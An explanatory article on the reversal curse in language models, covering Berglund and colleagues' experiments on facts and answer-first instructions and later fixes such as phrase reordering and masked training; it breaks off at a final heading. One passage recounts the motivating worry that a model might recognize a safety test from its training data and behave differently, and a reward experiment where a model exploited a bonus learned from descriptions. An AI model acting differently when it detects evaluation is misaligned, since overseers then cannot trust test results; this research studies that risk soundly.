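# The reversal curse for instructions: when a language model learns "answer with A when you see Q" but cannot answer Q

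## The reversal curse and the experiments on facts

A language model shows the reversal curse when it is trained on text where A comes before B and then fails to produce A when given B. A model that has learned from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may correctly answer who Tereshkova was. But it may fail to answer who the first woman in space was if its training text never put the description before the name. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect in three experiments on GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama-1, which newer systems have long since replaced. Two of the experiments concern facts, and the third concerns instructions about how to answer particular questions. Llama-1 models followed these instructions when the question came before the answer in the sentence, but almost never when the answer came first.

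### Learning from training and reading from the prompt

All these systems are autoregressive language models, which learn to predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Finetuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller dataset, usually by the same procedure. Finetuning suits experiments well because an experimenter can invent a person, finetune a model on sentences about that person, and know every sentence about them in the training data. For a real person such as Tereshkova, nobody outside the company that made a commercial model knows exactly which sentences it was trained on or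 how their parts were ordered.

After training, the model's weights stay fixed and it continues the user's prompt. Information is in context when it is in the prompt, and out of context when the model must recall it from training. Models can also reason out of context to some degree. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and requiring an immediate answer. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two separately learned facts without writing down the year. Reversing a single sentence seems much easier than combining facts in this way.

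### The definition

Let *n* be a name and *d* a description, and suppose the model has trained on "*n* is *d*" but never on "*d* is *n*". The model suffers from the reversal curse, as Berglund and colleagues define it, if

$$P_{\text{LLM}}(n \mid d) \le P_{\text{LLM}}(n_r \mid d)$$

where $n_r$ is a random name. In words: given the description, the model finds the right name no more likely than an arbitrary one. This is a demanding standard. A model that usually answered wrongly but still leaned a little towards the right name would not meet it, because the lean would show that training had built some link from description to name.

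One reason to expect a model that learns "*n* is *d*", where *n* is a name and *d* is a description, to find "*d* is *n*" more likely is that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. But language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true, and Berglund and colleagues concede that no prompt can directly reveal whether a model has "deduced" anything. Their better argument is statistical. People vary the order of their sentences, so a body of text that contains "*n* is *d*" is more likely to contain "*d* is *n*" than a reversed sentence that pairs a name and a description at random. A good predictor of text should therefore raise its estimate of the second sentence after seeing the first, without using logic.

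### Experiment 1: invented celebrities

To test this, the team had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only one person. For instance, Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The team randomly sorted the facts into three subsets of 30. The name always came before the description in the first subset and after it in the second. Facts in the third appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn the general pattern that such facts appear both ways round.

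Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order, since earlier work had shown that paraphrases help a model generalize from what it reads. That makes 900 documents for each one-order subset and 1,800 for the two-order subset, or 3,600 in all, every document a short sentence about one celebrity. After finetuning GPT-3 on the whole set, the team prompted it with questions and sentence openings absent from training, ten for each fact in the one-order subsets. They scored the output by exact-match accuracy, the share of test questions for which the model's output is identical to the expected answer. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these averages:

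| Order in the training text | Test in the same order | Test in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is less of a weakness than it looks, because the model has to reproduce a whole description and exact match counts any altered word as an error, whereas a name is short and fixed. The reverse test gives the model whichever came second in training, the name or the description, and asks for the one that came first. The strictness of exact match doesn't explain the reverse results, because the model failed to produce names as well as descriptions.

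Guessing at random among the 30 right names would succeed about 3% of the time, so the finetuned model did worse than chance. A later rerun suggests why. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same data and compared the probability of the right name with those of three wrong ones. Accuracy was again near zero. Whatever description the prompt contained, the model always gave higher probability to names it had learned to predict at the end of training sentences, and the right names had appeared only at the beginning.

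Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the effect, and none worked. They varied the learning rate and batch size on a small GPT-3 and on Llama-7b, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1, and reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases of each, and a small GPT-3 scored 99.9% at supplying the name in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. They also switched to prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a short string of artificial input in front of the prompt. Llama-7b then predicted the reversed sentence about Daphne Barrington no better when the prompt gave her description than when it gave someone else's.

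### The log-probability test

Exact match can miss a small amount of learning, because a faint association might make the right name more likely but not likely enough for the model to output it. So the team also looked at the model's probabilities for the facts that had appeared name first.

For each of the 30 facts, they gave the finetuned model ten prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability it assigned to the correct name. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. They then compared the 30 averages for correct names with the 30 for random names, using a paired t-test to check whether the means differed and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distributions differed. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, each finetuned three times, and neither test showed a statistically significant difference in any of the twelve comparisons.

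The averages make it unlikely that the null result hides a small effect, even though thirty pairs is a small sample. In eleven of the twelve runs, the random name had a slightly higher average log-probability than the correct one. In the third run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which came closest to significance, the average was −10.20 for the correct name and −9.26 for the random name. If the models had learned a weak link from description to name, the correct name should tend to have the higher average.

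### The same facts in the prompt

GPT-3 can reverse such a sentence when the sentence is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed this with an in-context version of the experiment. They gave the model three worked demonstrations of the task, then the statement in one order, and asked for the other order. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which missed one of 30 in one direction (96.67%).

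The comparison slightly favors prompting, since the prompted model had the relevant sentence in its context, while the finetuned model had to find one fact among many. Lampinen and colleagues made the conditions more similar by placing the entire training dataset in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model then reversed the facts almost perfectly, although it could not do so after finetuning on the same sentences.

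Results on small finetuned models have changed little since. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on the invented-celebrity data with ordinary next-token prediction, and reverse accuracy was still near 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise report near-zero success for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on forward facts alone, though changing the training data raised it to 50%. The invented celebrities are also unusual because nothing else in the training text relates to them. When Lampinen and colleagues finetuned a model on connected made-up facts about categories and their properties, it did somewhat better than chance on reversals, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts.

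### Experiment 2: real celebrities

In the second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 without finetuning, on facts from its ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child–parent pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 28%. In the paper's well-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Pfeiffer's son.

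Berglund, Tong and colleagues call this evidence tentative, mainly because they could not see GPT-4's training data. They suspect that text about famous people rarely puts the parent first, but they could not check, so the experiment does not test the reversal curse directly. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which would lower its accuracy on questions that start from an obscure parent. The team therefore repeated the test on Llama-1 base models, which had received no such training, and found the same asymmetry. They also noted, when they announced the paper, that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the Tom Cruise question correctly with a different prompt.

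The gap on real facts has since narrowed considerably. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took facts from Wikipedia and asked models either for the item that came later in the source text (a direct question) or for the one that came first (a reverse question). Among facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in a context similar to the original, it recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, the difference fell from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions in multiple-choice form were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one.

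That conclusion does not easily carry over to Experiment 1, where the log-probabilities showed no association to retrieve. A fact on Wikipedia has probably appeared elsewhere in a large training set, sometimes in the reverse order, whereas Daphne Barrington's film appeared only after her name.

### Where the finding came from

The reversal curse turned up as a by-product of *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, September 2023), in which an overlapping team asked whether a model could act on a description it had seen only in training. They worried that a model trained on papers about a particular safety test might recognize the test and behave accordingly, without any hint in the prompt. To study a simplified version of this, they invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and finetuned models on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training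 text contained no German replies by Pangolin. The test prompt then named the chatbot and asked an ordinary question in English, and the model passed if it answered in German.

After finetuning on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3-175B scored at most 6% across the seven tasks. It had scored 2% before any finetuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. The scores are low, but they show that the model can learn a behaviour from a description of it.

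Among the limitations of that work, Berglund and colleagues noted that a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict Smith's name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". They named this the "Curse of Reversal" and suggested adding training text with the items in shuffled order, much as people who train image models add mirrored pictures.

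Two other groups found the effect at about the same time, and Evans, who led the project behind *The Reversal Curse*, credits both as co-discoverers. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic data and found that they failed completely to generalize in reverse. This partly addresses the worry that the result of Experiment 1 is a quirk of finetuning. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influence a model's output, and found that texts with A before B influence the prediction of B from A far more than texts with B before A.

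The author statement in *The Reversal Curse* credits the team's discovery of the effect to Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, who came across it while working on the chatbot project. Lukas Berglund designed the two experiments on facts. Balesni and Stickland built the first version of Experiment 3, which is closer to the chatbot project. Its training text also tells a model how to respond, and the test is whether the model responds that way.

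## How the instruction experiment was run and what it found

The third experiment uses everyday questions with short answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Berglund and colleagues made these pairs by scraping the web and querying GPT-3. People would answer the book question in many ways, so the question alone doesn't determine the answer "Charlotte's Web". The finetuning data specifies it with an instruction, a sentence that states which answer to give to the question.

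### One pair, four texts

An instruction can put the question first or the answer first, and the team built a dataset for each order: QuestionToAnswer and AnswerToQuestion. For the pair about the book, the texts look like this:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction in QuestionToAnswer | Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web" |
| Instruction in AnswerToQuestion | Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?" |
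| Example, the same in both datasets | Q: What was your favorite book as a child? A: Charlotte's Web |
| Test prompt, the same for both | Q: What was your favorite book as a child? A: |

An English reader learns the same thing from either instruction. The example shows the behaviour, and the test prompt is the example with the answer removed. The prompt always starts with the question, so a model trained on QuestionToAnswer has to produce what came after the question in its instruction, while a model trained on AnswerToQuestion has to produce what came before it.

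The wording of the real instructions seems to vary more than these two patterns suggest. In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) reused the data to rerun the experiment and printed one of the answer-first instructions, which begins "The test requires you to answer", continues with "A: 1993" and ends with "Q: When did the Cold War end?" A model trained on this instruction has therefore seen the opening of the test prompt word for word, including the "Q:", but with the answer before it.

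The Cold War item is also useful because its answer, 1993, is unusual. Historians normally date the end of the Cold War to between 1989 and 1991, so a model that relied on its pretraining would probably get the question wrong. A model that answers 1993 almost certainly learned it from the finetuning data. "Charlotte's Web" is weaker evidence because it is a popular children's book that a model might name anyway.

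### The role of the examples

Each dataset covers 1,100 pairs. All of them have an instruction in the training data, and 1,000 also have an example there, which makes 2,100 documents if each text appears once. Guo and colleagues give matching figures for the answer-first data, with 2,000 training texts for the pairs with examples and 100 for the rest. Those 100 are the held-out pairs, whose examples the team kept for the test.

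The examples are meant to connect the instructions with the behaviour. A model trained on instructions alone might learn to complete sentences like "Answer this with that" without applying them to text that begins with "Q:". With 1,000 pairs that appear both as instructions and as examples, it could learn that an instruction predicts what comes after "A:" and apply the same pattern to the other 100 pairs.

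The idea of including examples came from the chatbot project, where Berglund and colleagues added descriptions of three extra chatbots together with demonstrations of their tasks. The demonstrations mattered less than the paraphrases, since with demonstrations alone GPT-3-175B did no better than an untrained model. Experiment 3 always includes the examples, so it can't show how much they contribute.

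In AnswerToQuestion, the examples also show the model the reversal that the test requires, because each of the 1,000 pairs appears answer first in its instruction and question first in its example. Berglund and colleagues compare this to the facts that they presented in both orders in Experiment 1. However, the examples' help is limited because a model can learn to answer those 1,000 questions by memorizing the examples without using the instructions. Once it has memorized them, further training does little to make it learn a harder method.

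Suppose the pair about the book is held out. The finetuning data then links the question to "Charlotte's Web" only in the instruction. Unless the model guesses, it can answer correctly only by recalling that instruction out of context and following it.

### Training

The team finetuned Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They trained separate models on the two datasets, so no model saw instructions in both orders. They used full finetuning, which can adjust every weight. Methods that use less compute freeze most of the weights and train a small addition, so a failure under one of them might only reflect how little the model could change.

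To find good settings, they first trained each size of model with twelve combinations of batch size and learning rate. The batch size is the number of documents the model processes before each weight update, and the learning rate scales the update. They tried batches of 8, 32 and 128 and learning rates of 1, 2, 10 and 20 millionths, which are close to the rates used in Llama-1's pretraining. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the dataset of 2,100 documents, which means about 80 updates with the largest batches and about 1,300 with the smallest.

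Because five epochs might be too few for a model to generalize in the harder direction, the team trained again for 20 epochs, using the best settings for each model size and five random seeds. Even on this small dataset, the 30-billion-parameter model typically took 20 to 160 minutes per epoch on eight Nvidia A100 chips, so a full 20-epoch run would take about 7 to 53 hours.

### Results

The team tested each model on the 100 held-out questions at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always output its most probable next token, and scored the answers by exact match. Models of all three sizes scored above 80% when trained on QuestionToAnswer and below 7% when trained on AnswerToQuestion.

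Over 20 epochs, accuracy on the reversed task fluctuated between 0% and 7% with no upward trend. If the models had been slowly learning the reversed link, accuracy should have risen. Model size also made little difference, and the 30-billion-parameter models stayed in the same low range as the smaller ones.

Strict exact-match scoring can't explain a gap of more than 70 points, because it applies equally to both datasets and the expected answers are of the same kind. With 100 test questions, the standard error is about 4 points for a score of 80% and less than 3 points for a score of 7%, so the number of questions isn't a serious problem either.

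An earlier version of the paper treated the experiment as a variation on Experiment 1 and put the details in an appendix. The final version moved it to the main text as an experiment in its own right. The design is the same in both, but the settings and the reported figures differ somewhat:

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sizes tried | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 8, 32, 128 |
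| Accuracy, question first | 88% at best | Above 80% for every size |
| Accuracy, answer first | 5% at best | Below 7% for every size |
| Argument that the low score is chance | Models without finetuning would reach about 5% at best by guessing plausibly | Trained answers are related in meaning to the test questions |

The earlier version also shows that the team chose settings by scoring the models on the 100 held-out pairs. Picking the best of many runs on the test questions tends to inflate a score, so the 88% for QuestionToAnswer is probably a little too high. The same practice strengthens the negative result for AnswerToQuestion, because even the most favorable settings produced almost no correct answers.

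### Whether 7% is chance

Berglund and colleagues attribute the low scores on AnswerToQuestion to chance, which would mean that the models learned no usable link from question to answer. That interpretation is not obviously right, because a model picking at random from 1,100 different answers would be right about 0.1% of the time and would most likely get none of the 100 test questions right. Seven correct answers would be far too many for random guessing.

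The team concede this in a footnote, where they note that 7% is more than a model would get by outputting trained answers at random. But they add that the answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model can do better than random by choosing one that fits. For example, a question about a favorite childhood book calls for the title of a children's book, which rules out nearly all the other answers in the dataset. A model that narrowed the choice to about 14 equally likely answers would be right 7% of the time.

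That explanation is plausible, especially since GPT-3 generated some of the pairs, and an answer written by one language model is likely to have a high probability under another. Llama-1 at temperature zero outputs its most probable answer, so it could get a question with an obvious popular answer right without being trained on the instruction. The same tendency would make it give a wrong answer to the Cold War question.

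The size of the fluctuations also fits guessing. If a model had a 3% chance of being right on each question, its scores on 100 questions would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Roughly one score in twenty would be 0, and about one in thirty would be 7 or more. This is a rough guide, because repeated scores from one training run on the same questions aren't independent. Still, a peak of 7% among many scores doesn't necessarily mean that any model reached a stable accuracy of 7%.

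But the same arithmetic would hold if part of the 3% came from weak learning. Separating learning from chance requires knowing how often a model guesses correctly when it has had no chance to learn the answer. The earlier version of the paper estimates this rate. The team prompted models that had not been finetuned on the data, and concluded that a model giving plausible answers at random would score about 5% at best. That is close to the finetuned models' scores, and it is the most direct evidence that those scores reflect chance. The comparison is imperfect because the finetuned models had read 1,000 examples from the same collection. Those examples could have taught them what sort of answer the dataset favors, and so improved their guesses on questions whose instructions they had never learned to use.

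The appendix captions describe the reversed accuracy as "likely worse than random chance", but according to the footnote, 7% is above random guessing. Both can be true only if the baselines differ. The footnote's baseline is a model that picks blindly among the trained answers, and the captions' baseline is presumably one that picks plausible answers.

### Two checks the team did not report

A better baseline would be a control model trained on the same data without the 100 held-out instructions. Its training data would still include the other 1,000 instructions and all 1,000 examples, so it could learn the format and the typical answers but not the missing pairs. If its scores also ranged from 0% to 7%, that would strongly support the interpretation that the AnswerToQuestion models performed at chance. If it consistently scored 1%, those models would seem to have learned something from the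 held-out instructions.

Members of the same team had used this kind of control in the chatbot project. In one experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained models by trial and error to write film reviews. Each review earned up to one point for positive sentiment and ten more for being in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model previously trained on descriptions of the German-speaking Pangolin chatbot quickly learned to earn the bonus and reached an average reward of about 9.2. A control model, whose earlier training differed only in leaving out these descriptions, never learned to do so and stayed below 1, which shows that the descriptions caused the difference.

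A control is less necessary for the high QuestionToAnswer scores because the AnswerToQuestion models nearly serve as one. They trained on pairs from the same collection and on examples in the same format, so they could gain just as much from lucky guesses, yet they scored below 7%. Guessing can therefore explain only a small part of a score above 80%, and the question-first instructions must account for most of it.

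The experiment also lacks the log-probability test that the team used for facts, so we can't tell from the low accuracy whether answer-first instructions made the right answers slightly more probable.

The test would need some adjustment to work on instructions. With invented celebrities, one name is about as plausible as another, so a random name makes a fair comparison. But the answers in Experiment 3 depend on their questions. Even without finetuning, "Charlotte's Web" would be more probable than "1993" after the question about the book. A difference in probability between the right answer and a random one would therefore be little evidence that the model had learned the instruction.

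The control model would solve this problem too. For a held-out question $q$ with answer $a$, one could compare the two models' log-probabilities for the same answer:

$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{with}}(a \mid q) - \log P_{\text{without}}(a \mid q)$$

"With" stands for the model whose training data includes the held-out instructions, and "without" for the control. The plausibility of the answer affects both terms and largely cancels out. An answer-first instruction might also make its answer more probable after any question, because the model has seen that answer more often, so one would want to subtract the average change after unrelated questions. If the remaining difference averaged about zero over the 100 held-out pairs, the models would have learned no detectable link from question to answer. A positive average would mean that they had learned a link too weak to show up in exact-match scores.

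## Why word order matters, and what changes when training changes

Next-token training minimizes the loss, which for each text is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Both forms of instruction contain the same question and answer, but they train the model to make different predictions.

### What each instruction trains

Let $q$ be the question and $a$ the answer. The connecting words are the same in every instruction and soon cost the model almost nothing, so they can be left out. The loss on a QuestionToAnswer instruction is then

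$$-\log P(q \mid \text{Answer}) \;-\; \log P(a \mid \text{Answer } q \text{ with})$$

and the loss on an AnswerToQuestion instruction is

$$-\log P(a \mid \text{Answer with}) \;-\; \log P(q \mid \text{Answer with } a \text{ when you see})$$

The test depends on $P(a \mid \text{Q: } q \text{ A:})$, the probability of the answer given the question. The first loss contains this probability with different wording, but the second loss doesn't contain it. In the second loss, the model has to predict the answer from "Answer with", which is the same for all 1,100 pairs, so the best it can do is spread its probability over all the answers. The 1,000 examples train the model to predict the answer from the question, but only for their own pairs.

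Yet the two quantities that AnswerToQuestion trains are enough to work out the missing one. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(q \mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_{a'} P(q \mid a')\,P(a')}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $a'$. Suppose that a model has learned the instructions perfectly and that every answer belongs to one question. Then $P(a)$ is 1/1,100, $P(q \mid a)$ is 1, and $P(q \mid a')$ is 0 for every other answer, so $P(a \mid q)$ is 1. If two questions shared an answer, $P(a)$ would double and $P(q \mid a)$ would halve, which gives the same result. A model whose probabilities were consistent would therefore get every held-out question right, provided it could also carry the pair over from the wording of the instruction to the wording of the test. The models trained on QuestionToAnswer managed that last step more than 80% of the time.

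But the loss doesn't require the probabilities to be consistent. Two models could assign identical probabilities to every answer-first instruction and still give completely different answers to the test prompt. Applying Bayes' rule directly would also take a lot of computation, since the model would have to check how strongly each candidate answer predicts the question.

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the reversal curse in terms of the order in which a model predicts tokens. By the chain rule, the probability of a text can be written as a product of conditional probabilities in any token order, so a text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such products. All of them should be equal, but a left-to-right model trains on only one, and it can be optimal on that one and poor on the rest.

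### What the weight updates do

Since the loss does not determine $P(a \mid q)$, the model's answer depends on what else the updates change. Berglund and colleagues offer only a brief sketch of an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may slightly change its representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update is "myopic" because it depends on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later need to predict A from B. In an answer-first instruction, A is "Charlotte's Web" and B is the question about the book. In this account, the update adds information about the question to the representation of the title, but the test prompt gives the question and the model must produce the title.

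Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved this idea for very simple models in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. In the simplest one, everything the model learns is stored in a single matrix $\Theta$, where the entry $\Theta_{ij}$ is the score for token $j$ following token $i$. Training on "$i$ then $j$" raises $\Theta_{ij}$ but not $\Theta_{ji}$, the score for the reverse order. For a transformer with one layer, they proved that the probability of the trained direction approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse stays at or below $1/M$, the chance of picking the right token at random from a vocabulary of size $M$.

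Their training data also contained other pairs in both orders, much as AnswerToQuestion contains 1,000 pairs both as instructions and as examples, but these pairs didn't help. Such pairs didn't help a 24-layer model either. It trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order only, and when tested on those 60 in the missing order, it never did better than a uniform guess. However, the proofs assume that the model starts with essentially no information about the tokens, and most of the experiments represent each entity by a single token. Llama-1 had already learned a great deal about books and questions before finetuning, so the proofs explain how the failure can arise but don't establish that it arises this way in Llama-1.

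Berglund and colleagues note that their sketch does not rule out symmetric storage. Although each update is myopic, many updates on text that contains many facts in both orders could, in principle, lead to weights that store A and B symmetrically. An update on one order would then improve the other too. This did not happen to any measurable extent in their experiments.

### Order or wording

The two instruction forms differ in wording as well as order, so a model might fail because it can't convert one phrasing into the other. Guo and colleagues separated these two possibilities, although they did so with facts about celebrities and their parents and not with the instructions. They trained four copies of Llama-7b on 1,513 child–parent pairs, each copy with a different sentence pattern, and asked each one eight kinds of question. Here A is the child and B the parent:

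| Training sentence | Questions with the names in the trained order | Questions with the names reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A's father/mother is B | 92.5–99.8% | 2.4–9.7% |
| A is B's child | 62.9–98.9% | 1.1–1.5% |
| B is A's father/mother | 94.2–98.7% | 2.0–6.5% |
| B's child is A | 98.2–99.3% | 0.7–1.3% |

The model in the last row is the clearest example. It was trained on "child", yet it answered "B is whose father/mother?" correctly 99.3% of the time and "Whose child is A?" only 0.9% of the time. It could use a relation word it hadn't seen with these names, but it could rarely go from the second name to the first. The only low same-order result was 62.9%, because the question asked for either the father or the mother and "A is B's child" doesn't specify which one B is.

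Guo and colleagues also tried to elicit the answer with worked demonstrations that stated a fact in the trained order and then reversed it. The gap remained about as wide. This makes sense because, to restate the trained sentence, the model has to begin with the name it is trying to find. The same would apply to an answer-first instruction, since its first informative words are the answer.

### Retraining on reordered instructions

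If the missing prediction is the problem, training on it should remove the failure. Guo and colleagues tested this on the data from Experiment 3. They used a second language model, Vicuna-13b, to cut each training sentence into phrases. They then trained Llama-7b on each sentence with its phrases in the original order, reversed, or shuffled, each with a probability of one third. The words within a phrase kept their order, and tags marked the rearranged sentences. Training still used next-token prediction and ran for 20 epochs.

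With ordinary training, the model scored 100% in the trained order and 3% in reverse, which agrees with the original experiment. With the reordered phrases, it scored 90% and 87%.

The figures for the trained order come from the answer-first wording that the model had trained on, so 100% means that it could continue its instructions in the direction it had learned them. This is not a rerun of the QuestionToAnswer condition, and the result isn't comparable to the original score of more than 80%. Only the reverse score corresponds to the original test.

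The size of the pieces made a large difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the three-order training with pieces of a fixed number of words:

| Pieces that changed places | Answer-first test | Question-first test |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 100% | 3% |
| Single words | 81% | 10% |
| Two words | 84% | 19% |
| Three words | 91% | 32% |
| Four words | 88% | 20% |
| Five words | 90% | 52% |
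| Phrases | 90% | 87% |

The dip at four words may be due to chance, as there were only 100 questions, or to where the cuts fell. The overall trend fits Kitouni and colleagues' explanation. Reversing an instruction word by word turns the book title into "Web Charlotte's" and the question into nonsense. The model then learns to produce "Web" after a scrambled question, but in the test it sees an intact question and must produce "Charlotte's" first. The model must instead be trained on text in which the question and the answer change places but each stays whole. In a toy task with made-up keys and values, Kitouni and colleagues found that token-by-token reversal left backward accuracy at 0%, whereas reversing whole entities solved the task.

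Reordering is also risky because many statements can't be reversed. If Alice likes Bob, Bob may not like Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed entities without marking the change, their model made the wrong inference 44% of the time. Adding marker tokens around the reversed text reduced this to 0%. The tags that Guo and colleagues used probably serve the same purpose.

The 87% result is strong evidence that the order of the training text caused the original failure, since it came from the smallest model in the original experiment, trained on the same question–answer pairs. Reversing the phrases of the Cold War instruction puts "Q: When did the Cold War end?" before "A: 1993", which is nearly the test prompt with its answer. The reordered data therefore trains $P(a \mid q)$ directly, so the result is not evidence that the model learned to infer one direction from the other, and it is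 no exception to the reversal curse.

### Other training methods, tested on facts

Later work has tried several other ways to fill the gap, but with facts and made-up relations rather than the instruction data. The simplest is to write the missing text. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence and to draw inferences across the dataset, then added the results to the finetuning data. On the invented celebrities, Gemini 1.5 Flash then reversed facts about as well after finetuning as it did with the dataset in its prompt. The method works because a model that can reverse sentences in context can write the missing training text. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test it on AnswerToQuestion, where it would mean rewriting the answer-first instructions as question-first ones.

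Masking trains a model to predict in the missing direction without new sentences. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave Gemma-3 4B a copy of each sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and trained it to predict the complete one. When a name is hidden, the model has to predict it from the description after it. Reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities rose from near 0% to 45.0%. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words, reached 86.4%.

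They then repeated the training without ever masking the source, the entity that comes first in the trained sentence. Accuracy fell to 0% for both models. In another test, on sentences of the form "A > B", they masked A and the relation but never B. The masked-word model then failed to produce B even in the forward direction, although B had been visible at every step. So the model has to predict a name from the right context during training, and seeing the name in the text isn't enough. In an answer-first instruction, the source is the answer, so the analogous training would have to mask "Charlotte's Web" and leave the question visible. They did not test this.

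Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined whether models store the two directions symmetrically, by comparing the models' internal states for a fact, its reverse and other facts. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, even in models that could now answer the reverse question. For the masked Gemma, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether the difference between two states came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model had stored two separate entries rather than one that works both ways. But the distances were measured on only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a nonlinear link.

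Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and they write by filling in a masked text step by step. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, finetuned two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on facts in one order. When tested in the reverse order on facts about parents and children, the two models scored between 44% and 54%. Three left-to-right models scored between 0.5% and 16%, and the newest of these, Qwen-3.5 4B, scored at most 3%. The models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

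Jeon and colleagues argue that masking can't be the whole explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to recover A from a B on its right, but the reverse question puts B on the left. To answer it, the model has to store the link from B to A in a way that doesn't depend on position. They tested this on small one-layer models with made-up token pairs, keeping the masking the same and varying only how the model represents position. Reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% on sequences of ten tokens, while a left-to-right model of similar size scored 0%. Instructions would add a difficulty that these tests leave out, because the model must also get from a sentence about how to answer to the answer itself.

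The Identity Bridge of Ma and colleagues is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that a model must train on the reverse direction. They kept left-to-right training and added sentences that convey nothing new. For a married couple, the training text states that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The test asks for the wife of Bob. Llama-3.2-1B reached 50% on this test after they finetuned it with the added sentences. They explain that many settings of the weights fit the training text equally well, and they proved for a one-layer model that the added sentences steer training towards a setting that also contains the reverse link.

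The effect is fragile, though. When the added sentence was "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal. Instead, it often learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% for names of one token to about 50% for two and 10% for three. Ma and colleagues didn't try the method on instructions, which pair a whole question with an answer that is often several tokens long.

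## What the instruction test adds to the tests on facts

Experiments 1 and 3 both finetune a model on text in one order and test it in the other, and their reversed scores are about equally bad. They differ in the kind of statement they use and in how much help they give the model:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of statement | Fact about an invented celebrity | Instruction for answering a question |
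| Models | GPT-3 with 350 million to 175 billion parameters; Llama-7b | Llama-1 with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters |
| Number of pairs | 90, with 60 in the test | 1,100, with 100 in the test |
| Help for the model | 30 facts in both orders; 30 paraphrases per fact and order | 1,000 examples |
| Test prompt | Ten new questions or sentence openings per fact | "Q: [question] A:" |
| Measures | Exact match; log-probability of the right name | Exact match |

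### Whether the reverse follows

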